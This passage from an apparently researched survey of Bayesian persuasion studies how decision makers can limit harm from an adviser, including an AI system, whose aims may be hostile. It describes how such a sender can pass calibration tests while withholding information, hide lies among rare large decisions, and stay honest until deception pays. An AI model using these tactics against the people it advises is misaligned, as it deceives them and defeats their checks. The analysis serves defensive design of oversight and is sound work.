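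Above 20%, this protection fails. If 25% of patients have the attribute, the system can report that none of them need treatment and that 53% of the rest do, which again averages to 40% overall. The hospital then treats the 75% without the attribute. At worst, they include the 60% of all patients who don't need it, and the hospital's payoff is −0.45, compared with only 0.25 in the best case.

Fudenberg and Liang use the term "efficient frontier" for the combinations of best and worst case that no other choice improves on. With 40% in need, the frontier has three corners. The last column of the table weights the best case by the alignment probability α and the worst case by 1 − α.

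| Corner | Patients the attribute isolates | Best case | Worst case | Optimal when α is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | Below 1/2 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Above 2/3 |

The hospital can reach the points between two corners by choosing between them at random. Each unit added to the best case lowers the worst case by one unit from distrust to hedge, and by two units from hedge to trust.

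The same reasoning applies to the car buyer. Suppose she lets an AI system use only one attribute, which 30% of cars have. The system can't persuade her to buy the other 70%, because at least half of them would have to be good, and she knows that only 30% of all cars are. A hostile system can therefore cost her at most 0.3 per car, and an honest one can earn her up to 0.3, so the advice is worth having once α exceeds one half. When the adviser can label every car as he likes, as in Dworczak and Smolin, α must exceed 0.7. If she can tolerate a loss of only 0.1 per car, she should choose an attribute that 10% of cars have, or several smaller groups that add up to 10%.

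When less than a third or more than two-thirds of cases are good, the frontier is a straight line from trust to distrust, with no hedge point. A hospital with many subgroups of patients should therefore hedge only in subgroups between those limits, and the value of α at which it should start differs by subgroup. By Fudenberg and Liang's formula, in a subgroup where 65% of patients need treatment, the hospital should hedge once α falls below 0.875, by isolating 30% of the patients. Where 52% need treatment, it should hedge only once α falls below about 0.52, because hedging there isolates just 4% of patients and gives up nearly all of the possible benefit. Once α falls below one half, the hospital should stop using the system in every subgroup.

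Sometimes the decision maker also knows roughly how much an attribute could reveal. The buyer might find one that could prove a car good but could never lower the probability that a car is good below some floor. A hostile system then does less damage, because even the worst cars it can promote are sometimes good. Fudenberg and Liang prove that such one-sided attributes are best for intermediate levels of trust when at most a third of cases are good. In the car market at α = 0.5, the best choice singles out 16% of cars, all of them good, and leaves every other car with a 16% chance of being good. The buyer gains 0.16 in the best case and loses 0.11 in the worst, for an average gain of 0.03, whereas an attribute without a floor would gain her nothing. With one-sided attributes available, she should shut the system out completely only when α is below about 0.29.

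The best case assumes that the system is honest and that the attribute happens to identify the right patients. If the attribute is unrelated to the need for treatment, an honest system adds nothing, while a hostile one could still get 19% of patients treated at random, a loss of 0.04 per patient. A cautious hospital should therefore want an α somewhat above the thresholds in the table. The protection also depends on the hospital knowing the overall share of patients in need, and on the system not inferring other attributes from the data it receives. It applies only to a treatment rule for a whole population, because someone asking about a single case, such as a buyer asking about one car, has no base rate that would expose a lie.

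### Keeping a self-interested sender partly ignorant

Giving a hostile sender less information always makes it less dangerous. If the sender is instead self-interested and must follow an announced policy, the effect of giving it less information depends on what it wants.

Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, models a regulator who can limit what the sender learns. One of the paper's examples can be restated with a car dealer as the sender. A third of the cars are good, a third have a fault that hurts only the buyer, and a third have a fault that also costs the dealer money, for example through warranty claims. Buying is worth 1, −1 and −1 to the buyer, respectively, and a sale is worth 1, 1 and −1 to the dealer. A dealer who knows each car's type recommends the first two types. Half of the cars he recommends are good, so the buyer breaks even on average.

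Now suppose he may learn only whether a car is good. If it isn't, it is equally likely to have either fault, and selling it would bring him 0 on average. He no longer gains by recommending faulty cars along with good ones, so he recommends only good cars. The buyer's payoff rises from 0 to 1/3, the most she could get with full information. Ichihashi concludes that consumers gain if privacy rules let online sellers collect just enough data to make accurate recommendations, but not enough to steer purchases in their own favour.

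Ichihashi shows how to find the best cap when the decision maker has two options. The method swaps the two parties' roles, so that the decision maker chooses the signalling policy and the sender chooses the action. If any cap helps the decision maker, the best one is the policy she would choose in this reversed game.

Capping what the sender knows does not help against the dealer on commission. Ichihashi proves that if the sender prefers the same action in every state, the decision maker gets the same payoff as she would without advice, no matter how much the sender knows. A less informed dealer still recommends as many doubtful cars as the buyer will tolerate. A cap also cannot help when there are only two states, whatever actions are available, provided the sender has a single best policy. Limiting what a sender knows can make it honest only if in some cases it would rather the decision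 maker said no.

### A response rule that makes disclosure pay

The dealer's best policy in the original market leaves the buyer with nothing because he knows she will buy as soon as her posterior reaches one half. She could instead commit publicly to buying with a probability equal to the square of her posterior. She would then buy a quarter of the cars that are equally likely to be good or bad, 81% of those that are 90% likely to be good, and all of those she is certain are good.

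If the dealer must follow a policy that the buyer can observe, he now does best to tell her whether each car is good. The share of cars he sells is the average of *p*² over all her posteriors *p*. Since *p*² is never larger than *p*, this share can't exceed the average of *p*, which by Bayes' rule equals the prior of 0.3. It reaches 0.3 only if every posterior is 0 or 1. Full disclosure therefore sells 300 cars in 1,000, and any other policy sells fewer. His old policy of recommending 300 good cars and 300 bad ones would sell 150. Under full disclosure, the buyer gets 300 good cars and no bad ones, and earns 0.3 per car.

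The square is one case of a general principle used in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024). When a sender's payoff is a convex function of the posterior (one that curves upwards), spreading the posteriors out never hurts the sender, so revealing as much as possible is optimal. The buyer also loses nothing by following the rule if it works, because her posteriors are then 0 or 1, and at those values she does what she would have done anyway. She needs the commitment only so that the dealer believes she would turn down some cars that looked worth buying.

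The rule backfires against a hostile sender. If he reveals nothing, her posterior stays at 0.3. She buys 9% of cars, loses 0.4 on each on average, and so loses 0.036 per car in the market. He can't do better than this. At posterior *p*, the rule brings her *p*²(2*p* − 1), and

*p*²(2*p* − 1) = −0.018 − 0.06*p* + 2(*p* − 0.3)²(*p* + 0.1).

The last term is never negative. Her posteriors average 0.3, so the other two terms average −0.036, and the sum of all three can't average less than that under any policy.

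She can avoid buying a car she expects to lose money on by applying the square only when her posterior is at least one half and not buying otherwise. The argument for full disclosure still holds.

The buyer can also demand more certainty. If she buys only when her posterior is at least 0.75, the dealer recommends 300 good cars and 100 bad ones, and she earns 0.2 per car. If she insists on certainty, she earns the full 0.3, but only if the dealer knows exactly which cars are good. If he can offer only an inspection that passes 90% of good cars and 20% of bad ones, her posterior can never exceed 0.66, so a buyer who insists on certainty buys nothing.

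| When she buys | Dealer knows each car's quality | Dealer has only the inspection | Hostile sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever it is worth it on average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With probability *p*² | 0.30 | 0.055 | −0.036 |
| With probability *p*², but never if *p* is below 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Only if *p* is at least 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Only if certain | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The middle two columns assume that the dealer wants sales, and every column assumes that the buyer can see the policy. With the inspection, the buyer can earn at most 0.13. She gets nearly all of that if she sets a threshold just below the best evidence the dealer can produce, but nothing if she sets it above that evidence. A buyer who is unsure how much the dealer knows should therefore prefer a rule that rises gradually.

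The buyer could also judge the policy as a whole. In *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the decision maker can commit to ignoring every message unless the sender's policy gives her a large enough payoff. The standard model gives the sender two advantages: it knows the state, and it makes the first offer. Lin and colleagues argue that most of the sender's power comes from making the first offer. The car market example supports this. If the buyer first commits to ignoring any policy worth less than 0.3 to her, the dealer can sell 300 cars if he complies and none if he refuses. The gains now go to the buyer, even though the dealer has the same information as before.

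If neither side can move first, they have to bargain. Each bad car the dealer recommends gives him one more sale and lowers her payoff by 1, so when she earns *x* per car, he sells a share 0.6 − *x* of the cars. Without an agreement, both get 0. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to predict or prescribe a fair division, maximises the product of the two gains, *x*(0.6 − *x*). The maximum is at *x* = 0.3, which is full disclosure.

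### When the sender offers only words

All of these rules depend on the buyer seeing the dealer's policy. Under cheap talk, where nothing binds the dealer to a policy, he calls every car good, so her purchases can't depend on a car's quality. If she buys a share *s* of all cars, she loses an average of 0.4*s* per car offered, so she does best never to buy. The square rule again has her buy 9% of cars and lose 0.036 per car offered.

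A response rule can do more against cheap talk when the sender is indifferent between two responses that suit the decision maker in different states. But Iakovlev (2026) points out in *Adversarial Elicitation* that even then, her guaranteed payoff under full commitment is no higher than without communication. To get truthful reports from a sender who wants the same thing in every state, she has to make him indifferent between his messages, and an indifferent sender may just as well send an uninformative one.

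Iakovlev shows that a decision maker can sometimes guarantee herself a higher payoff by committing only part of the time. For example, a lender chooses a loan between 0 and 1 for an applicant who always wants a larger one. When she uses her own judgement, she lends more the more likely she thinks the project is to be good, from 0 if she is certain it is bad to 1 if she is certain it is good. She announces that a program will decide half the cases, lending 1 to applicants who say "good" and 0 to those who say "bad", and that she will decide the rest herself.

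If applicants use both messages, both must lead to the same loan on average. Saying "good" gets an applicant 1 more whenever the program decides, so it must get him 1 less whenever the lender decides. This requires her to lend 0 after "good" and 1 after "bad", which means that applicants with bad projects always say "good" and those with good projects always say "bad". Their reports therefore fully reveal the quality of their projects. Iakovlev calls this the Socrates effect.

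In this simple version, the program makes exactly the wrong loans. A better design leaves most cases to a program that accounts for what the reports mean, and keeps just enough human discretion that applicants still report something useful. Iakovlev proves that when the agent's information is a yes or no, this design guarantees the decision maker as much as the best rule under full commitment could give her, even in the least favourable equilibrium. A human reviewer can therefore be worth keeping even if she judges less accurately than the program, because her presence changes what applicants report.

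The guarantee has a large exception, because it does not cover equilibria in which every applicant sends the same message. Iakovlev acknowledges that no rule of this kind can eliminate those equilibria. The guarantee also does not help the car buyer, because even the best rule under full commitment earns her 0 against a dealer who offers only words.

### Restricting her own options

A buyer's promise to turn down attractive cars is hard to believe, so she might restrict herself more visibly, for example by making purchases costly. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) studies a decision maker who can attach costs to her own actions before the sender chooses a policy.

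Tsakas and colleagues show that a fixed cost doesn't help her. If she has to pay a third party 0.2 whenever she buys, she will buy only when her posterior reaches 0.6. The dealer responds by bringing it to exactly 0.6, where the gain from buying just covers the cost, so she still earns 0.

A random cost can limit the dealer's influence. Suppose that after the dealer has fixed his policy, the cost is drawn at random, as 0 half the time and otherwise uniformly between 0 and 1. At a posterior *p* of at least one half, the buyer then buys with probability exactly *p*. The dealer therefore can't sell more than 300 cars under any policy, and he can sell that many by revealing everything. Slightly higher costs would make full disclosure strictly best for him. Under full disclosure, she pays 0.25 on average for a good car, so she earns 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 per car overall. This is a quarter less than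 she would earn under the square rule, but she never has to act against her interests once she knows the cost.

Another option is a quota. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) gives the example of a professor who praises two graduates equally until he hears that the hiring committee can interview only one. He then admits that one of the two is a bit stronger. In the car market, suppose the dealer would rather sell good cars than bad ones, other things equal. A buyer who can buy at most 400 of 1,000 cars gets 300 good ones and 100 bad ones, and earns 0.2. If she can buy at most 300, she gets only good cars and earns 0.3.

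Su and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, tightening such a limit never hurts the decision maker, as long as it still lets her act correctly in every case and the sender is partly aligned. Partly aligned means that, for any given action, the sender is at least as well off when the action is right. A dealer on a flat commission barely meets this condition. He doesn't care which cars fill the quota, so the buyer depends on him to choose good ones when doing so loses him nothing. If he earns more on bad cars, he fills a quota of 300 with 150 good cars and 150 bad ones, and the buyer is back at 0. In one of Su and colleagues' examples without partial alignment, the limit even leaves the decision maker slightly worse off.

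With three states, a limit can hurt the decision maker even when the sender is partly aligned. In another of their examples, the sender pools the first two states to get its favourite action and reveals the third. Once she can take that action only half the time, the sender pools the leftover cases from the second state with some cases of the third to get its second-favourite action. Her payoff falls from 3 to 2.83. A quota is one of the more credible restrictions because a budget or a fixed number of places is easy to show to a sender, but a quota is reliable only for yes-or-no questions.

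### Choosing how much the sender may convey

The decision maker can also limit the number of different messages the sender may use. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies this limit for a committed sender, such as a school with only a few grades or an advertiser that may show only a few versions of an advertisement. The sender always does worse with fewer messages than it would like. The decision maker sometimes does better, because an extra message doesn't necessarily give her more information. A patient might gain by telling a doctor not to recommend surgery. With only two states, the limit doesn't help her, because reducing two messages to one leaves the sender unable to convey anything.

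*Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) lets the decision maker choose to observe the sender's action less precisely. In its example, a company's operations chief wants to close a branch if it is not viable, and two branches in three are viable. She can watch whether the branch manager invests in new equipment. He prefers to invest only if the branch is viable, but he cares twice as much about keeping it open. If she sees exactly what he does, a manager with a failing branch invests to make it look healthy. She learns nothing, keeps every branch open, and is right two times in three.

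She does better with an intermediary who tells her about a failure to invest only half the time. The manager of a failing branch can then save money by not investing and still have an even chance of keeping his branch open, which is just enough to make him honest. She closes half the failing branches and no viable ones, and is right five times in six. Whitmeyer proves that when the decision maker has two actions and cares about the message only for what it reveals, well-chosen noise helps her as much as committing to a response rule. She only has to commit to not looking more closely, because she always acts in her own best interest on what she hears.

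Noise works here because pretending costs the manager something. A dealer's praise costs him nothing, so blurring it only makes it vaguer.

### What speaks for each approach

Restricting what the advice can depend on requires neither knowledge of the sender's policy nor a promise from the decision maker to act against her own judgement. It is the better choice for an AI system whose aims are unknown, particularly when the system will advise on many similar cases and she knows in how many of them the right answer is yes. But it also limits an honest system's use of a rare attribute as much as a hostile one's. In the hospital example, hedging gives up half of the possible benefit to remove two-thirds of the possible harm.

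When the sender's motive is plain and its evidence is open to inspection, a response rule has more to offer the decision maker than a limit on her actions, because it can recover the entire value of full information from a sender that would otherwise leave her with none of it. A company that buys thousands of cars from dealers who must publish their test procedures could write such a rule into its purchasing software. A private buyer facing one dealer can't see the dealer's policy or make her own rule credible, so her safest restriction is still a low limit on what she can spend.

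## Testing a sender's record

A buyer who can't see the dealer's policy can still keep a record of what he says. If she sees only his messages, she can check how often he uses each one. If she also learns how the cars turned out, she can check whether his claims were right on average, which is a much stronger test.

### Counting messages

Suppose the dealer announces his best policy from the original market, under which he passes 300 good cars and 300 bad ones in every 1,000. The buyer sees the totals, 600 passes and 400 fails, but never learns which cars were good. Outsiders are often in this position, for example when a university publishes its grade distribution.

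Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask whether a seller would keep to such a policy. Their seller gets 2 for each car he sells and values each car he keeps at 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Under the announced policy, he sells 600 cars and keeps 400 bad ones, for a total of 1,200. He does better if he fails all 300 good cars and passes 600 bad ones. The totals are still 600 and 400, so the buyer notices nothing. He gets 1,200 from sales plus 300 from the good cars he keeps. If the buyer kept buying every car he passed, she would lose an average of 0.6 per car offered.

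A buyer who anticipates the swap buys nothing, and no other labeling policy would persuade her to buy. If she bought after one message, some good cars would have to carry it. Because her posteriors average 0.3, some bad cars would have to carry a message after which she didn't buy. The seller would then gain by swapping the labels on these good and bad cars. He ends up with 300, the value of the good cars he keeps, but would have earned 600 from honest labels if she could have relied on them.

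Lin and Liu call a policy credible if the sender can't gain from any change that leaves the number of each message the same. Every such change reshuffles the messages among the cases, and every reshuffle breaks down into cycles in which each case takes over the next one's message. So they need to check only cycles. Let *u* be the sender's payoff and (θ₁, *a*₁), …, (θₙ, *a*ₙ) any sequence of states and actions that occur together under the policy. The policy is credible exactly when, for every such sequence,

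*u*(θ₁, *a*₁) + … + *u*(θₙ, *a*ₙ) ≥ *u*(θ₁, *a*₂) + … + *u*(θₙ, *a*₁).

Two cars are enough to show that the seller's policy fails this condition. Selling the good car and keeping the bad one gives him 2 + 0 = 2, while selling the bad car and keeping the good one gives him 1 + 2 = 3.

A school with the same numbers passes the test. Suppose 30% of its students are able, and its payoff is 2 for placing an able student, 1 for placing a weak one and 0 for placing nobody. Any swap would give an able student's job to a weak one and lower the school's payoff by 1. The school therefore keeps to its best policy, recommending every able student and 3/7 of the weak ones, even though employers see only the grade totals.

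For a yes-or-no decision, if the sender gains more from a yes when yes is the right answer, as the school does, checking the totals is enough to hold it to the policy it would have liked to commit to. If the sender gains more from a yes when yes is wrong, as the car seller does, its messages can't credibly convey anything useful.

The dealer on a flat commission earns the same after any swap, so every policy is credible for him. Counting his messages therefore lets him sell the 600 cars that he could not sell under cheap talk. The buyer still gets 0, and she depends on his indifference, because a small bonus for clearing bad stock would make him swap.

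Lin and Liu find the same breakdown when competing buyers set the price. In their version of the market for lemons, buyers value every car more than its owner does, but good cars stay off the market because buyers can't recognise them. A seller who could commit would reveal the quality of every car and sell them all. If buyers see only the distribution of his messages, he can do no better than stay silent, because he would always want to sell slightly worse cars at the price of slightly better ones.

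Counting recommendations can limit the harm a hostile adviser does. In the 30% market, an honest adviser would recommend only 300 cars in 1,000. If a credulous buyer knows this and refuses to buy more, an adviser who inverts every report can cost her at most 0.3 per car offered, instead of 0.7. But if half the cars are good, inverted reports have the same totals as honest ones, so the count doesn't protect her.

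### Enforcing the totals over time

The buyer usually hears about one car at a time, so she can't wait for the totals before she acts. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) describes how the buyer can enforce the totals as the messages arrive. She divides her decisions into long blocks, gives each message a quota within the block, and acts on a message while it is within its quota. Once the dealer has used up his 600 passes, she treats any further pass as a fail, so an extra pass gains him nothing. She does the reverse if he runs out of fails first.

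She will sometimes overrule a dealer who follows the policy, because the number of good cars varies by chance. On average this affects about 12 messages in a block of 1,000, or 39 in a block of 10,000, so the share of messages affected becomes negligible as the blocks get longer. Jain proves that, if both sides are patient enough, quotas can sustain any outcome that is credible in essentially the sense Lin and Liu use, and any average of such outcomes. If the states are independent draws, no other outcome can be sustained.

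The method requires the buyer to overrule a message near the end of a block even when she believes it. Jain contrasts this with a 2022 result by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, in which the decision maker must act in her own best interest every time. Repetition then doesn't help a sender who wants the same thing in every state, so the dealer on commission again sells nothing. A company can solve this problem by writing the quotas into its procedures, since it loses very little by following them.

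If good and bad cars tend to arrive in runs, the buyer can also check the order of the messages. In one of Jain's examples, a state with two possible values stays the same from one period to the next with probability 2/3. The sender reveals the state in every odd period and repeats the same message in the following even period. If the two messages in a pair ever differ, the decision maker ignores the sender from then on. The sender could gain 0.50 in an odd period by swapping its messages, but it would then have to repeat the wrong message in the next period and lose 0.83, so it reports truthfully in odd periods. The decision maker earns an average of 2.33 per period, compared with at most 2 if she checked only the totals.

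The decision maker can detect some deceptions only by comparing the messages with the outcomes. In the class of processes that Jain considers, the sender can always invent a sequence of states with the same statistical pattern as the real one and report faithfully on the invented sequence. For example, an adviser does this by inverting every report in a market where good and bad cars are equally common and arrive in similar runs.

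### Choosing the quota

The buyer can also set the totals herself, instead of holding the dealer to the ones he announces. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) studies a decision maker who fixes how often she will take each action before the sender decides what evidence to produce. In the paper's example, a chief executive tells every division to dismiss 10% of its staff, whatever the performance evaluations show. The head of a division cares about both the company's value and the size of his division, and the chief executive doesn't know whether he wants it larger or smaller. Since the quota fixes the division's size, he designs the evaluation that best identifies whom to dismiss.

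The sender's payoff is the decision maker's payoff plus a bias *b*(*a*) that depends only on the action *a*. If she takes each action with a fixed frequency *q*(*a*), the bias contributes the sum of *q*(*a*)*b*(*a*) whatever evidence the sender chooses. The sender can then affect only the part of its payoff that it shares with her. This holds for a bias of any size or direction.

If the decision maker knows what evidence the sender can produce, the right quota earns her as much as an honest sender would. If she doesn't, she has to compromise, and in the car market Bergemann and colleagues' method gives a quota of about 225 purchases per 1,000 cars. If the dealer's evidence is worthless, she buys 225 cars at random and loses 0.09 per car offered. If it is good, she has to turn down some cars worth buying and forgoes at most 0.09 per car offered. If she had judged each car on the evidence the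 dealer chose to show her, she could have fallen 0.30 short of what his best evidence would have earned her. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no decision rule has a smaller worst-case shortfall than the best quota.

A rule that punishes the sender for offering anything but its best evidence is just as good if the decision maker knows what that evidence is. If she is wrong about it, she punishes the sender whatever it does, and takes a bad action for no benefit.

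The quota removes only a bias that is the same in every state. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this describes a generative AI system whose training rewarded the style of its output rather than its accuracy. It is a poor description of an auditor who gains from uncovering one particular kind of wrongdoing. If the sender's preferences could be anything, the best rule is still a quota, but the decision maker should set it as if the sender had only the minimum evidence he is sure to have. A buyer whose dealer may have no evidence would therefore buy no cars.

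### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Now suppose the dealer gives a probability that each car is good, and the buyer eventually learns the truth about every car. She can then test his calibration. If he is well calibrated, about 70% of the cars he calls 70% likely to be good will turn out to be good. She can run this test without knowing his policy or motives.

A forecaster can pass the calibration test without being informative. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says "50%" every day is calibrated, and so is someone who knows tomorrow's weather and always says "100%" or "0%". A sender that knows the true probabilities can group cases however it likes and still pass, as long as its forecast for each group is the group's average probability. It can't pass with forecasts that are more precise than its own knowledge.

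The dealer's best policy only requires him to pool good cars with bad ones, which he can do with calibrated forecasts. He can say "50%" about the 600 cars he recommends and "0%" about the rest, and the buyer still earns nothing even though both forecasts are correct. Calibrated forecasts must average to the overall share of good cars, which is the same restriction that Bayes' rule places on posteriors. Over a long series of cases, a sender that must pass a calibration test can therefore still get its full persuasion payoff, where the state is taken to be the sender's own best estimate of the probability.

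But calibration does protect the buyer from lasting harm. The no-harm argument applies to each group of cars with the same forecast, so over the whole series she does at least as well as if she had bought every car or none, whichever turned out better. This protection depends on the dealer's record, so she no longer needs to know his policy.

In practice, she rarely learns the truth about the cars she turned down. If the dealer uses only two messages and she knows the overall share of good cars, she can work out the missing figure from

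overall share = (share recommended × share good among these) + (share rejected × share good among these).

In a market where 90% of cars are good, an honest adviser would warn a buyer against 100 cars in 1,000. Suppose a hostile adviser gives the same number of warnings, but all against good cars. The buyer buys the other 900 and finds that 800 of them are good. Since she knows that 900 of the original 1,000 were good, she can infer that the 100 she rejected were all good. If the adviser uses more than two messages, or she doesn't know the overall share of good cars, she needs to inspect a random sample of the cars she rejected.

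### Making false forecasts costly

Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, ran a calibration test on Redfin, a property website that labels some listings "hot homes". The label is a claim that a home has at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, and 53.1% of them had an accepted offer in time. If the claim had been true, the probability of a share that low would have been below 0.01%. A sample of about 50 homes would usually have been enough to reveal a gap this large.

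In their model, the sender incurs a penalty for miscalibration, which represents damage to its reputation. The penalty is a parameter λ times the average distance between what the sender claims and the truth. Suppose the dealer says "50%" about 600 cars, 300 of which are good, and then adds one bad car to this group. His claims now imply 300.5 good cars, so the extra half car of miscalibration adds λ/2 to his penalty. If a sale is worth 1 to him and the buyer buys a recommended car with probability *b*, he gains *b* on average by adding the bad car. He therefore stays calibrated as long as *b* is at most λ/2.

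At λ = 1, the buyer can buy at most half of the recommended cars without tempting the dealer to exaggerate, so he sells 300 of every 1,000 cars. At λ = 2 or above, she can buy every recommended car, and he sells 600, as he would under full commitment. A heavier penalty makes the dealer easier to believe, but in his best equilibrium he keeps the whole benefit, and the buyer's payoff is 0 at every λ.

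A light penalty can lead the dealer to recommend the worst cars. In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, restated for 800 cars, 300 are good, 400 have a minor fault that costs the buyer 1, and 100 have a grave fault that costs her 2. With a heavy penalty, the dealer recommends the 300 good cars and 300 with minor faults. With a light one, he recommends the good cars, all 100 with grave faults, and only 100 with minor faults. The recommended and rejected cars now differ more, so moving a rejected car into the recommended group creates 0.8 of a car's worth of miscalibration, compared with 0.5 under the heavy-penalty policy. This larger amount makes up for the lighter penalty. Guo and Shmaya see a similar logic in Airbnb's "superhost" label, which requires hosts to cancel fewer than 1% of bookings. Customers can easily detect when such an extreme claim is false.

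Penalties for individual false statements can instead lead to full disclosure. Guo and Shmaya point out that this happens in earlier models of costly lying, where the sender has to name a state, if the cost of lying is high enough. A buyer who can impose penalties should therefore ask a well-informed dealer for a plain "good" or "bad" rather than a percentage, and charge him for every mistake. But a dealer who has only an imperfect inspection to go on would be charged for honest errors too, and might stop making recommendations.

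No test on a finite record can require perfect calibration, so the buyer must tolerate some error. *Persuasive Calibration*, by Feng and Tang (2025), shows how a misaligned sender would exploit this tolerance against someone who takes its forecasts at face value. The sender may choose any forecasts whose average distance from the truth is at most ε. With ε = 0.05, the car dealer can say "50%" about 700 cars, 400 of which are bad, and the buyer loses 0.1 per car offered. Overstating a probability by *x* overstates the value of buying by 2*x*, so in this market her loss relative to the best fixed rule can't exceed 2ε.

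Feng and Tang show that a sender whose payoff depends only on its forecasts does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones and reporting those in the middle accurately. They note that neural networks often show a similar pattern, so finding it in an AI system's forecasts is evidence of error but not of motive. For this measure of error, the sender can compute its best forecasts efficiently, unlike the adversary who has to choose which facts to hide in a complicated network. Allowing some error can sometimes help the decision maker. In one of Feng and Tang's examples, she does strictly better than when the sender must be perfectly calibrated.

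### How many cases a test needs

A buyer can detect gross deception quickly. If half the cars that the dealer recommends should be good, the probability that the first ten are all bad is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The probability that he is honest about his policy, given ten bad cars, also depends on what the buyer believed beforehand. Suppose she was 99% sure that he was keeping to the policy and 1% sure that he was recommending only bad cars. After ten bad cars, the odds in his favour fall from 99:1 to 99:1,024, so she should be about 9% sure that he is keeping to it.

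Small deviations take far longer to detect. Let *p* be the share of good cars that the dealer claims and *r* the true share. To wrongly accuse an honest dealer only 5% of the time and catch a dishonest one 80% of the time, she needs about

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842√(*r*(1 − *r*))) / (*p* − *r*)]²

cases. For a claim of 50%, this gives:

| True share of good cars | Cars needed | Average loss per car | Expected loss during the test |
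|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37 | 0.40 | 15 |
| 40% | 150 | 0.20 | 30 |
| 45% | 620 | 0.10 | 62 |
| 49% | 15,500 | 0.02 | 310 |

If the gap between the claim and the truth is half as large, she loses half as much per car but needs four times as many cars to detect it. A small exaggeration can therefore cost her more in total than a large one before she is likely to notice it.

These figures assume that she fixes the number of cars in advance. If she repeats the test after every purchase and stops at the first failure, even an honest dealer will fail sooner or later. She can avoid this by keeping a running score that starts at 1 and rejecting the claim if the score reaches 20. To test a claim of 50% against a suspicion of 45%, she multiplies the score by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.9 for each good car and 1.1 for each bad one. If the claim is true, the expected value of the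 score stays at 1, so the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the true share is 45%, the score takes about 600 cars on average to reach 20.

### How much harm can stay hidden

The same arithmetic limits the total harm a sender can do without much risk of detection. Suppose the buyer buys *n* recommended cars with similar stakes, learns how each one turns out, and knows the share *p* that would be good if the dealer were honest.

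1. With an honest dealer, the number of good cars varies around *np* with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which is at most √*n*/2.

2. Suppose a dishonest dealer replaces *D* good cars with bad ones. If *D* is more than about 2.5 standard deviations, the test described above will catch him at least 80% of the time. To keep the risk below that, he has to limit *D* to about 1.25√*n*.

3. Each replacement costs the buyer 2, because she misses a gain of 1 and takes a loss of 1. The total harm is therefore at most about 2.5√*n*.

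Over 100 cars, the limit is 25, or 0.25 per car. Over 10,000 cars, it is 250, or 0.025 per car. The total grows only as the square root of the number of decisions, so the average harm per decision shrinks towards zero. The timing of the dealer's replacements doesn't affect the final count, but he may save them for when getting caught no longer matters much to him.

The bound fails if the buyer doesn't know the honest share. If she can place it only within five percentage points, the dealer can stay five points below it indefinitely, and the harm grows in proportion to *n*, reaching 1,000 over 10,000 cars. The buyer can solve this problem by asking the dealer for probabilities, because the dealer's own claim then becomes the benchmark.

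However, testing the dealer against his own stated probabilities doesn't measure what he withholds. Suppose he says "50%" about 6,000 of the 10,000 cars offered. He can push the buyer about 190 below her no-advice payoff of 0 without much risk of detection. He also openly deprives her of 3,000, the entire value of full information, and the calibration test doesn't flag it. To bound this loss too, she would have to know how much he knows. If she is certain that he can tell good cars from bad ones, every car he recommends should be good, and the first bad one exposes him.

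The bound doesn't apply to a single very large decision, such as whether to buy the car with failing brakes. A lie about one purchase in 10,000 changes the number of bad cars by one, while chance typically changes it by about 50. Over 10,000 cases the dealer can lie about roughly 125 without being detected, and he will choose the ones where lying earns him the most. Weighting each outcome by its cost doesn't help, because the buyer observes the outcome of the purchase that matters only once, after she has paid.

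A good record on small decisions is therefore weak evidence about a large one, so she would need to verify the claim behind a large decision before acting on it. Sometimes she can instead split the large decision into small ones. If a dealer delivers only bad cars, a company that needs 400 loses 20 by ordering 20 at a time and stopping after the first batch, rather than 400 by ordering them all at once.

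## Senders that behave well until deception pays

A clean record counts in a sender's favour only if a dishonest sender would have been less likely to produce it. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the sender is aligned by

P(clean record | aligned) / P(clean record | hostile).

Suppose the buyer starts with an alignment probability α of 0.6 and an honest adviser never makes mistakes. If a hostile adviser lies about each small purchase with probability 0.1, the chance that he tells the truth about 20 in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. After 20 accurate reports, α rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.12) ≈ 0.93. But if he lies only about a large purchase, his reports on small purchases are as accurate as an honest adviser's, so α stays at 0.6 however many of them she sees. She needs 0.7 to follow his advice in this market, so she should still ignore him.

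### Building trust and spending it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. In Sobel's models, only actions can communicate reliability, so an adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. A hostile adviser also has a reason to do this, until he can gain more by deceiving than by preserving his reputation.

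The car market example shows when deception pays. Suppose the buyer takes advice on one car and then on an order worth *S* times as much, and learns after each decision whether the advice was right. If a hostile adviser lies about the first car, he leaves her 1 worse off than if he had told the truth, but she then knows he is hostile and ignores his advice on the order. If he tells the truth first and she still trusts him, he can lie about the order and leave her 0.7*S* worse off on average. He therefore waits to lie if *S* is more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

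At α = 0.8, a hostile adviser facing a large enough order always tells the truth about the first car, so the buyer learns nothing about whether he is hostile. She follows his advice on the order because 0.8 is above her threshold, and one time in five the adviser is hostile.

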